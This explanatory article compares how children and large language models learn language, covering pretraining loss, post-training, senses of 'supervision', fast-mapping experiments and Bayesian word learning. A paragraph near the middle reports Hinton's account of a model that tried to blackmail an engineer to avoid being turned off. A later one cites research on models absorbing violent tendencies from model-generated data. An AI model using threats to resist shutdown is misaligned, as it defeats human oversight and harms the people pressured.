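# How children and large language models learn language: few examples, teaching, and exposure to unselected text

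## How children and language models come by their language

Language acquisition is the process of learning to understand and speak a language. Nearly every child does most of this at home in about five years, before any formal lessons. A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models now write fluently in many languages, but they learn differently from children and from vastly more words.

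Researchers compare children with language models both to understand children and to build better models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives both reasons for holding a competition to train models on about as much language as a person encounters while growing up. A model trained on that amount is a more plausible stand-in for a child in research, and the competition might lead to training methods that need less data.

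### From babbling to sentences

Some learning happens before birth. In a 1986 experiment, Anthony DeCasper and Melanie Spence had pregnant women read a story aloud during the last weeks of pregnancy. After birth, the babies changed how they sucked on a pacifier when they heard that story, but not when they heard a new one.

Most of the progress in the first year is in hearing. Babies learn to tell apart the speech sounds of the language around them, and by about ten months they babble in strings of syllables. Many understand a few common words, such as "banana" or "hand", at six months, but first spoken words come at around twelve months. Most children put two words together ("more milk") before their second birthday. Over the next year or so their sentences get longer, though they leave out small grammatical words and say "goed" and "runned". They know most of the grammar of their language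 by the time they start school. Reading comes last and, unlike speech, requires lessons, usually for years.

Children learn words slowly at first and then faster, as Frank (2026) describes in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. A toddler may have heard "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. The popular idea that children need to hear a word only once therefore fits a four-year-old better than a one-year-old.

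Linguists have argued for decades about how much of a child's capacity for language is inborn. Noam Chomsky held that the speech children hear is too patchy to teach them grammar, so they must be born with a capacity specific to language. Others think that general learning abilities are enough, given what children hear and the people they talk with. The debate matters when comparing children with language models, because a difference in results might come from the learner rather than from the examples or teaching it received.

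### From tokens to a chatbot

A language model starts with written language, which children learn last. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the cycle that training then repeats. The training software runs a sequence of tokens through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and scores the mismatch. It then adjusts the weights to make the actual sequence slightly more likely.

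The score is the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the sum if p is 1 and a lot if p is close to 0. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average loss, also called cross-entropy.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a half-trained model produces these probabilities:

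| Tokens so far | Actual next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss for the sentence is 8.52, or 2.84 per token. "Chocolate" contributes the most because the model gave it a probability of only 0.02. If the next weight update doubled that probability to 0.04, the word's contribution would fall from 3.91 to 3.22. Nobody had to mark the model's guess, because the sentence already contained the answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

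Real models do much better than the invented one, at least on computer code, which is more predictable than talk about chocolate. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had an average loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that later models have gone below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means that the right token typically got a probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.8 means about 45 per cent.

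This first and longest stage is called pretraining, and a model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates that many current models take in one to ten trillion words, compared with ten to a hundred million for a young child.

The formula has no term for truth or politeness. If the next token in a forum post is an insult, the model lowers its loss by giving the insult a higher probability. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, that models must "be able to adopt any possible personality" because the documents come from all sorts of people. He explained that a reader halfway through a document knows a good deal about the writer's views, and that a model has to use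 the same clues to predict the rest.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. A base model given a question may answer it or may continue with more questions, since the web contains many lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further on chosen examples in which a good answer follows each question. The model then writes its own answers, which are scored by people or by another AI model working from written principles. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score the results. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes solving science problems and writing code in this stage, along with being helpful, honest and harmless.

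Still, people close to the work tend to give pretraining more of the credit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka says that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Hinton compared training a model by judging its answers to training a dog to behave nicely, and called the result "fairly superficial" because someone else can take the same model and shape it differently.

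### The argument from guided learning

The idea of teaching a machine like a child is older than language models. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, perhaps by pointing things out and naming them. He listed this education separately from "other experience, not to be described as education". He expected rewards and punishments to be only part of the teaching because they convey so little information.

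Today's models got most of their language from what Turing would have filed under other experience, and a common argument blames their faults on that. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Children learn language from a few examples, and models do not.
2. Adults teach children and correct their mistakes.
3. Models get no such help: their developers merely expose them to the internet.
4. This difference explains why models absorb offensive language.
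5. It also explains why models generalise worse, meaning that they cope less well with cases unlike those they learned from.

The first three statements describe the learners, and one can check them by observation. The last two are claims about causes, which could be false even if the descriptions were true. People often accept only part of the argument.

Alona Fyshe works in both computing science and psychology at the University of Alberta. A central question in her research is why such powerful models lag behind people in learning language (Vollick, 2023, *Alona Fyshe, Amii*). In *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, Fyshe (2025) writes that raising a baby the way developers train a model would mean putting the child in front of a web browser that opened random pages all day. The pages would come in no order of difficulty, so the first might as easily be a technical manual as a site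 for young children.

Fyshe notes that for at least part of the day, babies hear child-directed speech, the way adults talk to the very young. In Western cultures it has short, simple sentences, clear pronunciation and a sing-song tone. It also keeps to things a baby can follow, such as toys, food and whatever is in view. Babies and language models also learn words in different orders. The first words of English-learning babies include "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum". Models start with words such as "on", "you" and "his" because they tend to learn the most frequent words first, as Chang and colleagues found in the 2022 comparison that Fyshe draws on.

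Fyshe thinks the differences between how children and models learn language matter even if the model ends up fluent, and offers two failings of models as evidence. Models need a lot of guardrails to keep them from producing offensive language, partly because they learn "outside of the cultural context in which babies learn language". Experiments also suggest that models sometimes rely on memorisation when they seem to be reasoning. Fyshe writes that differences in training may explain such differences in behaviour. There is also a practical reason to study them, since more human-like training might take less computing power.

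This position is more careful than the five steps, since Fyshe says "in part" about the offensive language and "perhaps" about the role of training. In the essay, adults help babies by choosing and shaping what they say to them. It doesn't mention parents correcting their children's grammar or children learning a word from a single example. The point about cultural context is also separate from a complaint about bad web pages. Fyshe does not explain how cultural context works, but one natural reading is that a child who hears a swear word also sees who said it, to whom, and how everyone in the room reacted. Text records only some of this. If this reading is right, a model trained only on respectable books could still miss part of what a child learns about when a word gives offence.

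Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics stresses what children do for themselves. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the same institute, contrasts models, which learn "primarily, and passively, from written text", with children, who crawl towards toys, put things in their mouths and point, and so keep creating new chances to learn. This supports the idea that models lack something besides words, but a toddler who explores is not being taught. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) raises the related possibility that next-token prediction leaves out the communicative side of language, which many researchers think is crucial for acquisition.

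*Once Upon a Time* (2025), a study of small models that learn to tell stories, supports the claim about few examples. It argues that next-word prediction needs several exposures to each word, and that a model may need some higher-level feedback to learn from less data. In a 2024 news report that Portside reposted, Wai Keen Vong, an AI researcher at New York University, said of the difference in quantity, "We don't get given the internet when we're born."

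Hinton has made a stronger claim than Fyshe about how internet text affects a model, and his claim concerns conduct rather than vocabulary. In the session that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes, he described a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. Nobody had trained it to do that, he said; it had learned to "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet". Hinton also thinks that models get more than exposure to text. In the interview with Stewart, he described people who look at a model's unpleasant output and mark it as bad, which is a kind of correction. Base models learn almost entirely from exposure, but the assistants that most people use are also corrected.

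The claim about generalisation is also too vague to test. It might mean that a model handles new cases worse than a child who has met the same number of words, or that today's largest models handle them worse than people do, regardless of how many words each has met. The second version is now hard to defend in at least one field. According to OpenAI, as reported by overfeed.news, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That would still be compatible with children learning more from each sentence.

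Children and language models differ in how much language they get, who chose it, what order it comes in, whether anyone responds to them, what else they can see and touch, and what they are made of. Because all these differences are present at once, observation alone cannot show which of them causes a fault in the model. To find out, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant. The BabyLM competition does this for quantity by capping the training text at 10 million or 100 million words, as The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* explains, while leaving teams free to vary the method.

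## What "supervised" and "unsupervised" mean for each learner

People who argue from guided learning call children supervised and models unsupervised. But "supervised" can mean at least four things, and a learner can have one of them without the others:

- Labelling: someone gives the learner an input together with the right answer, such as a photograph and the word "dog". This is the sense engineers use.
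- Correction: someone responds to what the learner has produced, and the response depends on how good it was.
- Selection: someone chooses what the learner meets, with an eye to what it will learn.
- Norm enforcement: someone makes clear to the learner, by approval, disapproval or punishment, what people may and may not say.

Correction and norm enforcement overlap, since a scolding usually follows something the child said. But correction responds to language errors, such as "I goed", while norm enforcement responds to offensive speech, such as swearing, even when it is grammatical. Norm enforcement can also affect a learner who has said nothing, such as a girl who hears her brother get told off.

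### How prediction came to be "self-supervised"

In machine learning, supervised learning means training on inputs paired with answers, called targets. A program that sorts photographs gets thousands of pictures, each with a label such as "cat", and adjusts its weights until its answers match the labels. An unsupervised program gets only the pictures and looks for structure in them, for instance by grouping similar ones. Supervised learning doesn't require a person to watch over the program. *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) quotes a standard textbook as saying that the term still applies when a machine has collected the targets.

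Neither "supervised" nor "unsupervised" describes next-token prediction well, as an early experiment shows. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used 29 words to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words each, and joined them into one stream of 27,354 words. A small neural network received the words one at a time and had to predict the next. In the part of the stream that ran "woman smash plate cat move man", the target for "woman" was "smash", and the target for "smash" was "plate". Each word was the target for one prediction and then part of the input for the next.

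After the network had made six passes through the stream, Elman grouped the words by how similar its internal activity was for each one. Nouns had separated from verbs, living things from objects, and people from animals. The training was unsupervised in the sense that Elman gave the network no labels for these classes. But he carefully supervised what it saw by building the sentences from 15 templates, such as a person eating a food.

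Elman wrote in a follow-up, *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), that the task involves "what might be called 'self-supervised learning'", because the environment supplies each target a moment later and an outside teacher has little to do.

During pretraining, a language model is trained to predict every token, but nobody chose those tokens to teach it. People wrote the text for other reasons, such as to keep in touch with a friend or sell a sofa.

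A parent who corrects a child is responding to that child's mistake. The text that a model's guess is compared with was written before the guess and does not depend on it, so the comparison is not correction in the same sense, though it can look like it. Children may also learn in the model's way. Elman suggested that they silently predict what other people will say, and that a failed prediction is an indirect sign that they have a rule wrong.

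Psychologists had studied learning without a teacher long before this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to a 1930 experiment in which rats explored a maze for days without reward. When food appeared, they immediately showed that they already knew the layout. Powers's *Experiments in Unsupervised Language Learning* described a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold as showing that a learner could not master a certain class of formal languages without "either a teacher or a critic". Roughly, a teacher provides labels and a critic provides corrections, and "unsupervised" means learning without either.

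"Self-supervised" had several early uses, and the survey *Self-supervised Learning* (2020) traces the term to robotics, where one sensor's readings can label another's. De Sa's *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* illustrates the same idea with a cow, which a learner sees without a label but often with a "moo", so it can use the sight and the sound as labels for each other. De Sa tested this on recorded vowels with two networks, each trained using the other's guess as the answer. The best version classified 79 per cent of the vowels correctly, compared with 80 per cent for a supervised method and 72 per cent for an unsupervised one, even with the best possible labels added afterwards to the unsupervised method's results.

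The newer name, "self-supervised", caught on much later, though it often describes the same methods as "unsupervised". Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, said in 2016 that if intelligence were a cake, most of it would be unsupervised learning, with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. In February 2019 he repeated the analogy but replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", as Synced (2019) reported. He explained on social media that the old word was "both a loaded and confusing term", according to Hernandez-Garcia. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, which *Baby Scale* (2026) cites, used the old word in its title that same year: *Language models are unsupervised multitask learners*. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) notes that in research on images, most papers from before 2020 use "unsupervised" and later ones use "self-supervised".

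LeCun and Ishan Misra wrote in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that "unsupervised" suggests the learner gets no supervision, whereas self-supervised learning uses far more feedback than ordinary supervised learning does. *A Survey on Self-supervised Pre-training for Sequential Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) repeats the estimates from LeCun's cake analogy: reinforcement learning provides one number per attempt, supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits of information per example, and self-supervised learning millions. A single sentence provides far less than that, but a large model trains on trillions of tokens, and each one is a target. Measured by the amount of feedback, pretraining is therefore the most supervised stage. Cost is another reason developers rely on pretraining, since people have to produce the labels for supervised learning. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised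 Learning* (2023) names the supply of labelled data as the limit on supervised methods.

Hernandez-Garcia would drop the distinction. The paper argues that "self-supervised" and "unsupervised" are mostly brand names for kinds of supervised learning, and that children get plenty of supervision too. Parents point at things and name them, and children learn broad words such as "dog" before the names of breeds. The paper even counts evolution as supervision, with natural selection as the supervisor. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks children learn unaided. But if evolution counts, every child's learning is supervised, regardless of what the parents do.

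### Eight cases

The Open Encyclopedia places learning tasks on a continuum between supervised and unsupervised, but one scale can't represent all four senses, because a learner may get a lot of supervision in one sense and none in another. The table classifies some familiar cases. "Labelling" here means labels that a person supplied, not the targets that any text already contains.

| Case | Labelling | Correction | Selection | Norm enforcement |
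|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent points and says "dog" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A child overhears two adults talking | No | No | No | No |
| A recast: the child says "I goed" and the parent says "Yes, you went" | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| A scolding for a swear word | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A raw web crawl: pages that a program collects by following links | No | No | No | No |
| A filtered web crawl | No | No | Yes | No |
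| Fine-tuning on answers that people have written | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Reinforcement learning from human judgements | No | Yes | Partly | Usually |

Overheard speech and raw web text are both unsupervised input. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that a model in pretraining encounters countless conversations without taking part in any of them. A child who overhears a conversation is in a similar position, but can see who is talking and can join in.

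Naming a dog for a child is most like fine-tuning a language model on written answers. In both, someone prepares the right answer in advance, regardless of what the learner would have said. Some of the written answers may also be polite refusals to repeat a slur, so the table entry under norm enforcement is "Sometimes".

The recast is harder to classify. It is a correction, but it is also partly a label, because it supplies the right wording for something the child was trying to say. It also involves some selection, since the parent fits the reply to the child's meaning. A human judgement in reinforcement learning carries less information, because it marks an answer as poor without showing a better one. Developers choose the questions, while the model writes the answers it will learn from. Whether the judgements enforce norms depends on the judges' instructions, which usually require them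 to mark down offensive answers.

Filtering pages that contain swearing out of a model's training data applies a norm without teaching it to the model. Someone decided that those pages were unfit, but the model is never trained on them and gets no sign that anyone objected. Parents do something similar when they switch off the television before a violent film starts.

Models usually get correction late in training, but developers could provide it earlier. *Once Upon a Time* replaces part of the prediction stage with writing stories for a teacher model that gives feedback. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, to study how parents' responses might help child-like models learn grammar.

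### The swearing parents and the children's library

Suppose a child grows up with affectionate, attentive parents who swear all the time. They name everything in the park and correct every mistake. When the child says "I goed to the bloody shop", the parents reply, "You went to the bloody shop, did you?", which corrects the verb but gives the child another example of the swear word. The child has had labelling and plenty of correction, and will probably become a fluent speaker who swears.

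A teacher or a grandmother would probably soon put a stop to it by enforcing a norm, which is the kind of supervision the parents left out. More grammar lessons would not have had the same effect.

Suppose that a developer trains a model only on children's books, with no labels, no judgments of its output, and no later training. The developer has influenced the model only by selecting its text, yet it will hardly ever swear, because that text contains very few swear words. It might still reproduce the rudeness found in children's books, including the ugly stereotypes in some older ones. It also wouldn't have learned that swear words offend people, so if a user typed one, nothing in its training would lead it to treat the word differently from any other rare word.

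The books would have to be written by people, or at least by models without harmful tendencies. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that AI models can pick up violent tendencies from data that other models produced, even when the data contain no references to violence. If a model wrote the text, choosing it by its visible content may therefore not keep such tendencies out.

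The two experiments show that offensive language can spread even when correction is plentiful, and can be nearly absent without any correction. Neither shows how much each kind of supervision matters in real families or models.

Hinton makes a similar distinction in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024. He said that people can reward and punish a child or an AI system, but that the main control they have is "demonstrating good behaviour". He complained that chatbots learn from all the text their developers can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which nobody would use to teach a child to read. His complaint is about how the text is selected, so it would still apply if the chatbot later received a great deal of correction, just as the swearing parents still set a bad example in manners even though their grammar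 is good.

### What each claim needs

The claim that adults teach children and correct their mistakes involves at least two senses of "supervised". Teaching could mean labelling or selection, both of which differ from correction. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other, since a family could name every animal at the zoo and never react when a child says "goed".

The claim that models get no such help is true only if all three are missing. It holds for a base model trained on a raw crawl, which has only the targets in the text itself, but not for one trained on filtered text, because someone selected what that model would read.

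Missing supervision can explain why models pick up slurs only if that supervision would keep slurs away from a learner (selection) or teach the learner not to use them (norm enforcement). Correcting grammar does neither, as the swearing parents show. The common argument therefore switches from supervision that might make a child fluent to a different kind that might make a child polite.

One can repair the claim by keeping to the second kind throughout. Adults watch their language around children and object when children swear, while pretraining on raw web text includes neither. This version is closer to Fyshe's essay, which mentions specially curated speech and cultural context, and experiments can test it.

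Even the repaired version applies only to base models. The chatbots people use have normally had labelling from written answers, correction from human judgements, and norm enforcement wherever the judges marked down offensive replies. If the developers filtered the crawl, the chatbots have had selection too. A lack of supervision therefore can't be the whole explanation when such a chatbot produces a slur. Aydin and colleagues blame the timing of the supervision, arguing that a model takes in most of its patterns of reasoning, and whatever values the raw text carries, during pretraining, so that later training is like "putting lipstick on a pig". They propose rewriting and ordering the text so that good values come first, but this is a sketch they have not tested.

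## How children learn a word from one or a few examples

When a parent points and says "dog", the child hears a label but isn't told what it covers. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this problem famous in 1960 with a story about a linguist who goes hunting with speakers of an unknown language. In Samuelson and McMurray's version, in *What does it take to learn a word?*, a rabbit hops past and a hunter shouts "gavagai", which could mean "rabbit", "hopping", "fluffy", "dinner" or "get it!". Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe a child with the same problem, who hears the word "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs by. The word might cover all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals, only Max, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Max fits all these meanings, so pointing at him more carefully would not show the child which one is right.

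Children usually arrive at the right meaning of a word, and sometimes they seem to do so after hearing it once. But learning a word involves working out which thing the speaker means, remembering the word later, and finding out what else it applies to. *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978) uses "wolf" as an example. A child must learn that it is a noun, that wolves are animals, that a Siberian wolf is one kind of wolf, and that a creature she may have been calling a dog has its own name. She could point to the wolf in a picture book long before she knew all that.

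### Chromium, koba and roke

Carey and Bartlett wanted to know how much a three-year-old could learn from a single casual encounter with a word. They asked nursery teachers to use "chromium", meaning olive green, in an ordinary request. A teacher took a child aside, pointed to two trays and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could pick the right tray without attending to the new word, by avoiding the red one.

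Seven to ten days later, someone else showed the children nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 children chose olive. But so did six of 20 other children who had never heard the word, perhaps because olive looked like the odd one out. The difference was too small to rule out chance. After ten weeks the children heard the word twice more, and ten of the 19 then chose olive, a result still just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

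Other tests showed partial learning. After the single encounter, one child called olive "crum". Eight children understood a quiz about which words name colours, and four of them accepted "chromium" as one but rejected an invented word, "tearval". By the end, some children thought "chromium" was another word for green. One of them answered "I know, green" when the experimenter asked whether chromium was a colour. Others seemed sure that olive had its own name but couldn't remember it. Eight children showed no learning, and only one got everything right.

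Carey and Bartlett called the first quick link between a word and its meaning fast mapping, and the long process of completing that link extended mapping. They concluded that about half the children had learned something from one encounter. Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015), in *Young children retain fast mapped object labels better than shape, color*, find this less convincing, because children who had never heard "chromium" did no worse at finding it. The experiment that made fast mapping famous is therefore fairly weak evidence that children remember a word after one example.

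Lori Markson and Paul Bloom got a stronger result in 1997 with names for objects. Preschoolers and adults played with ten objects, six of them unfamiliar. Some participants heard the experimenter call one object a "koba", some heard that her uncle had given her one of the objects, and some saw her put a sticker on one. A month later, children and adults could still pick out the koba and the uncle's gift, but the children had forgotten which object had the sticker. Markson and Bloom argued that children have no special system for learning words, since they remembered a spoken fact as well as a new word.

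Sandra Waxman and Amy Booth replied that children treat names and facts differently. Preschoolers who learned the name "koba" for an object applied it to other objects of the same kind, but they did not consistently do so with the fact "my uncle gave it to me". Holland, Mather and colleagues (2016) point out in *Get Your Facts Right* that this is sensible, since a gift from an uncle is usually a fact about one object. When they told children that an object came from a place called Modi, which could easily be true of a whole kind of thing, the children were much more willing to extend the fact. The difference between names and facts may therefore come from the facts the earlier researchers chose.

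Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast mapping across time*, repeated the koba game but gave participants less help remembering the word. The experimenter said "Let's measure the koba" once and called everything else "this" or "toy". Most three-year-olds could pick out the koba immediately afterwards, but far fewer could after a week or a month, and university students also forgot it.

In a second experiment, the researchers restored the help. The experimenter told some children that the object was special, named it six times for some, and had some say "koba" themselves. Only the children who received all three kinds of help showed no significant forgetting over the month. Each group had only 18 children, so the experiment could have missed a moderate amount of forgetting even in that group. Those children had also heard the word six times and said it aloud, so they had more than one example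 of it.

Holland, Simpson and Riggs found that how well children remember a new word also depends on the kind of word. They taught 354 three- and four-year-olds the word "koba", which named an object for some children and a colour, shape or texture for others. The table shows how many of those who first picked the right item could find it again among five. Two of the five were familiar items that already had names, so Holland and colleagues set chance at one in three.

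| What "koba" meant | Correct after five minutes | Correct after a week |
|---|---|---|
| An object | 71% | 58% |
| A colour | 60% | 37% |
| A shape | 76% | 36% |
| A texture | 49% | 36% |

After a week, children still performed above chance only on the name for an object. Carey and Bartlett may have set a harder test by choosing a colour word.

Two-year-olds forget much sooner. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, showed children of that age two familiar objects and one strange one, and asked for something like "the roke". The children chose the strange object 69 per cent of the time, according to Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*. Five minutes later they had to find the roke among three objects, all of which they had seen before, and they did no better than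 chance. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, note that the children had met eight new names, which is a lot for one session. Children did no better in a shorter version with only three requests. In that version, 12 of 20 children picked the right object, and only three of those 12 still knew it five minutes later.

The children did better if the experimenter also pointed out the object and named it. Handling the unfamiliar objects beforehand also helped. In Kucker and Samuelson's experiment, ten of the 13 children who had handled the objects and then chosen correctly could still find the right one five minutes later. Hearing the new words beforehand did not have the same benefit, with six of 18 children succeeding. This fits Caroline Rowland's emphasis on what children learn by exploring for themselves.

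A two-year-old can therefore work out which object a speaker means but remember almost nothing of the answer afterwards. This resembles in-context learning, in which a language model uses an example in its prompt without its weights changing. *Remembering New Words*, a review of memory in early word learning, notes that much of the research that followed Carey and Bartlett tested children with no delay. Such experiments cannot show whether a child remembers a word later.

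### What narrows the guess

Children favor some of Quine's possible meanings over others. They tend to assume that a new word refers to a whole object, so they would sooner take "gavagai" to mean the rabbit than its ears or fur. They also tend to extend a name to other things of the same shape, which psychologists call the shape bias. A child who learns that a curved wooden thing is a "dax" will usually call a curved wire thing a dax too, but not a straight piece of the same wood.

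Linda Smith and colleagues showed in 2002 that children can learn the shape bias, though it could also be inborn. Over seven weeks, they taught 17-month-olds four invented names. Objects that shared a name had the same shape but differed in features such as colour and material. Afterwards, the children used shape to extend other new names to unfamiliar objects. Outside the laboratory, they also learned more names for things than untrained children did. The study was small, and its lessons were more orderly than children's experience at home. Still, many early words, such as "cup", "ball" and "spoon", are for things with a typical shape, so children could also learn the bias from everyday life. If they do, a four-year-old who gets a word right from one example is relying on what she learned from many earlier examples.

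Two-year-olds who fetch the roke are showing mutual exclusivity, a preference for giving a new word to something that doesn't yet have a name. Researchers disagree about what reasoning, if any, is behind it. The child may assume that each thing has only one name. She may think about the speaker, in an account that Halberda (2003) describes in *The development of a word learning strategy*, and reason that he would have said "car" if he had wanted the car, so the new word must mean the other thing. She may simply match new words with new things. Samuelson and McMurray suggest that she may not need the word to choose the new object, because young children are drawn to whatever is newest. Dogs can do something similar. In 2004, researchers in Germany reported that Rico, a border collie who knew the names of about 200 toys, could fetch an unfamiliar toy when he heard an unfamiliar name.

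Mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each object has only one name, doesn't always hold, since a dog called Max is also a dog, an animal and a pet. *Where's the Advantage?*, from 2021, reports that mutual exclusivity helps children first link a word to an object but gives them no long-term advantage over other strategies in remembering the word.

Children also use a speaker's attention to work out what a word refers to. In experiments by Dare Baldwin in the early 1990s, an adult looked at one toy and named it while a toddler was busy with another. By about 18 months, toddlers attached the name to the adult's toy rather than their own. A child who learned only by linking words to whatever she was looking at would have attached the name to her own toy.

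The child and the speaker are often looking at the same thing anyway. Samuelson and McMurray describe head-camera recordings showing that toddlers often have only one or two objects in view when someone names one. Toddlers have short arms and hold things close to their faces, and parents tend to name whatever the child is already attending to. Quine's linguist faced a harder problem because he had a whole landscape to consider. But a child who sees only Max still can't tell from that view whether "dog" means all dogs or only Dalmatians.

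### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum's answer is that children weigh possible meanings by a rule of probability known as Bayes' rule. Call a possible meaning h. Then:

p(h given examples) ∝ p(examples given h) × p(h)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the meaning was before the child saw any examples. Perfors (2014) explains that the prior generally stands for the biases a learner brings, so a preference for whole objects could go here. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of seeing these particular examples if h is the right meaning. For n examples that all fit h, Xu and Tenenbaum set it at:

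p(examples given h) = (1/size of h)ⁿ

If any example doesn't fit h, the likelihood is zero. This formula, called the size principle, favours the smallest category that contains all the examples. For example, suppose the child's world has 1,000 animals, of which 100 are dogs and 10 are Dalmatians. Someone uses the unfamiliar word "fep" and picks an example at random from the things it covers. If "fep" means "Dalmatian", the chance of picking Max is 1 in 10. If it means "dog", the chance is 1 in 100.

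Suppose also that the child starts out expecting words to name everyday categories such as dogs, so the prior is 90 per cent for "dog" and 5 per cent for each of the others. The new probabilities are the priors multiplied by their likelihoods, then scaled to add up to 100 per cent.

| Possible meaning of "fep" | Size | Before any examples | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
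| Dalmatian | 10 | 5% | 36% | 98% |
| Dog | 100 | 90% | 64% | 2% |
| Animal | 1,000 | 5% | 0.4% | Under 0.001% |

When a child hears a new word used for one Dalmatian, the best guess is that it means "dog". If the child hears it used for three Dalmatians, it almost certainly means "Dalmatian", because it would be a suspicious coincidence for a speaker who meant dogs in general to pick three of the same breed. If there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, each new Dalmatian multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower meaning by ten. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, preschoolers and adults followed this pattern, generalising more narrowly from three examples of one breed than from a single example.

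The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose the child walks past a Dalmatian breeder's kennels, points at three dogs in turn and asks whether each is a fep, and the breeder truthfully says yes each time. Her route, not the meaning of "fep", determined which dogs she asked about. The breeder would say yes whether the word meant "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", so the likelihood of these answers is 1 under all three meanings. The probabilities stay at 5, 90 and 5 per cent, however many Dalmatians are in the kennels.

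In both cases the child gets three correct labels, but she can draw the narrower conclusion only if she believes that someone who knows the word chose the examples because the word applies to them. The speaker has to choose her examples from the right category, but she need not be giving a lesson. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a second 2007 paper and found that people generalised more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher supplied the examples. Lewis and Frank repeated the test in five experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and found the same effect, but smaller.

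Studies have also disagreed about the advantage of three examples over one. John Spencer and colleagues argued in 2011 that it appears only when learners see all the examples at once, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. They reasoned that seeing three Dalmatians side by side makes people notice what the dogs have in common. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) tested 511 people online and found the effect whether the examples appeared together or one after another. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 studies to find out why the earlier results conflicted. They found that the results depended little on the timing of the examples and more on the order of the trials, such as whether people had already answered questions about single examples.

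Another result is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. On that account, a child who knows more about kinds of dogs should be quicker to notice that all three examples are Dalmatians, and so generalise the word less broadly. But Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, found that children who knew more about the categories generalised more broadly. Perfors says that when people depart from the predictions, researchers can change the assumed biases or add limits such as poor memory. This makes the approach useful for exploring explanations but difficult to refute. The formula also uses all three Dalmatians as if the child remembered each of them perfectly, although two-year-olds have trouble with memory.

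### Learning over many situations

A child may not have to work out a word's meaning the first time she hears it. Over several days, she could notice that there is usually a ball around when she hears "ball", while the dog, the chair and the grandmother are there only some of the time. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

In 2008, Linda Smith and Chen Yu tested whether babies of 12 and 14 months could learn words by combining information from many scenes. Each screen showed two objects while the babies heard two invented words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. But across 30 screens, shown in less than four minutes, each of the six words always came with the same object. Afterwards, the babies looked longer at the object that matched the word they heard.

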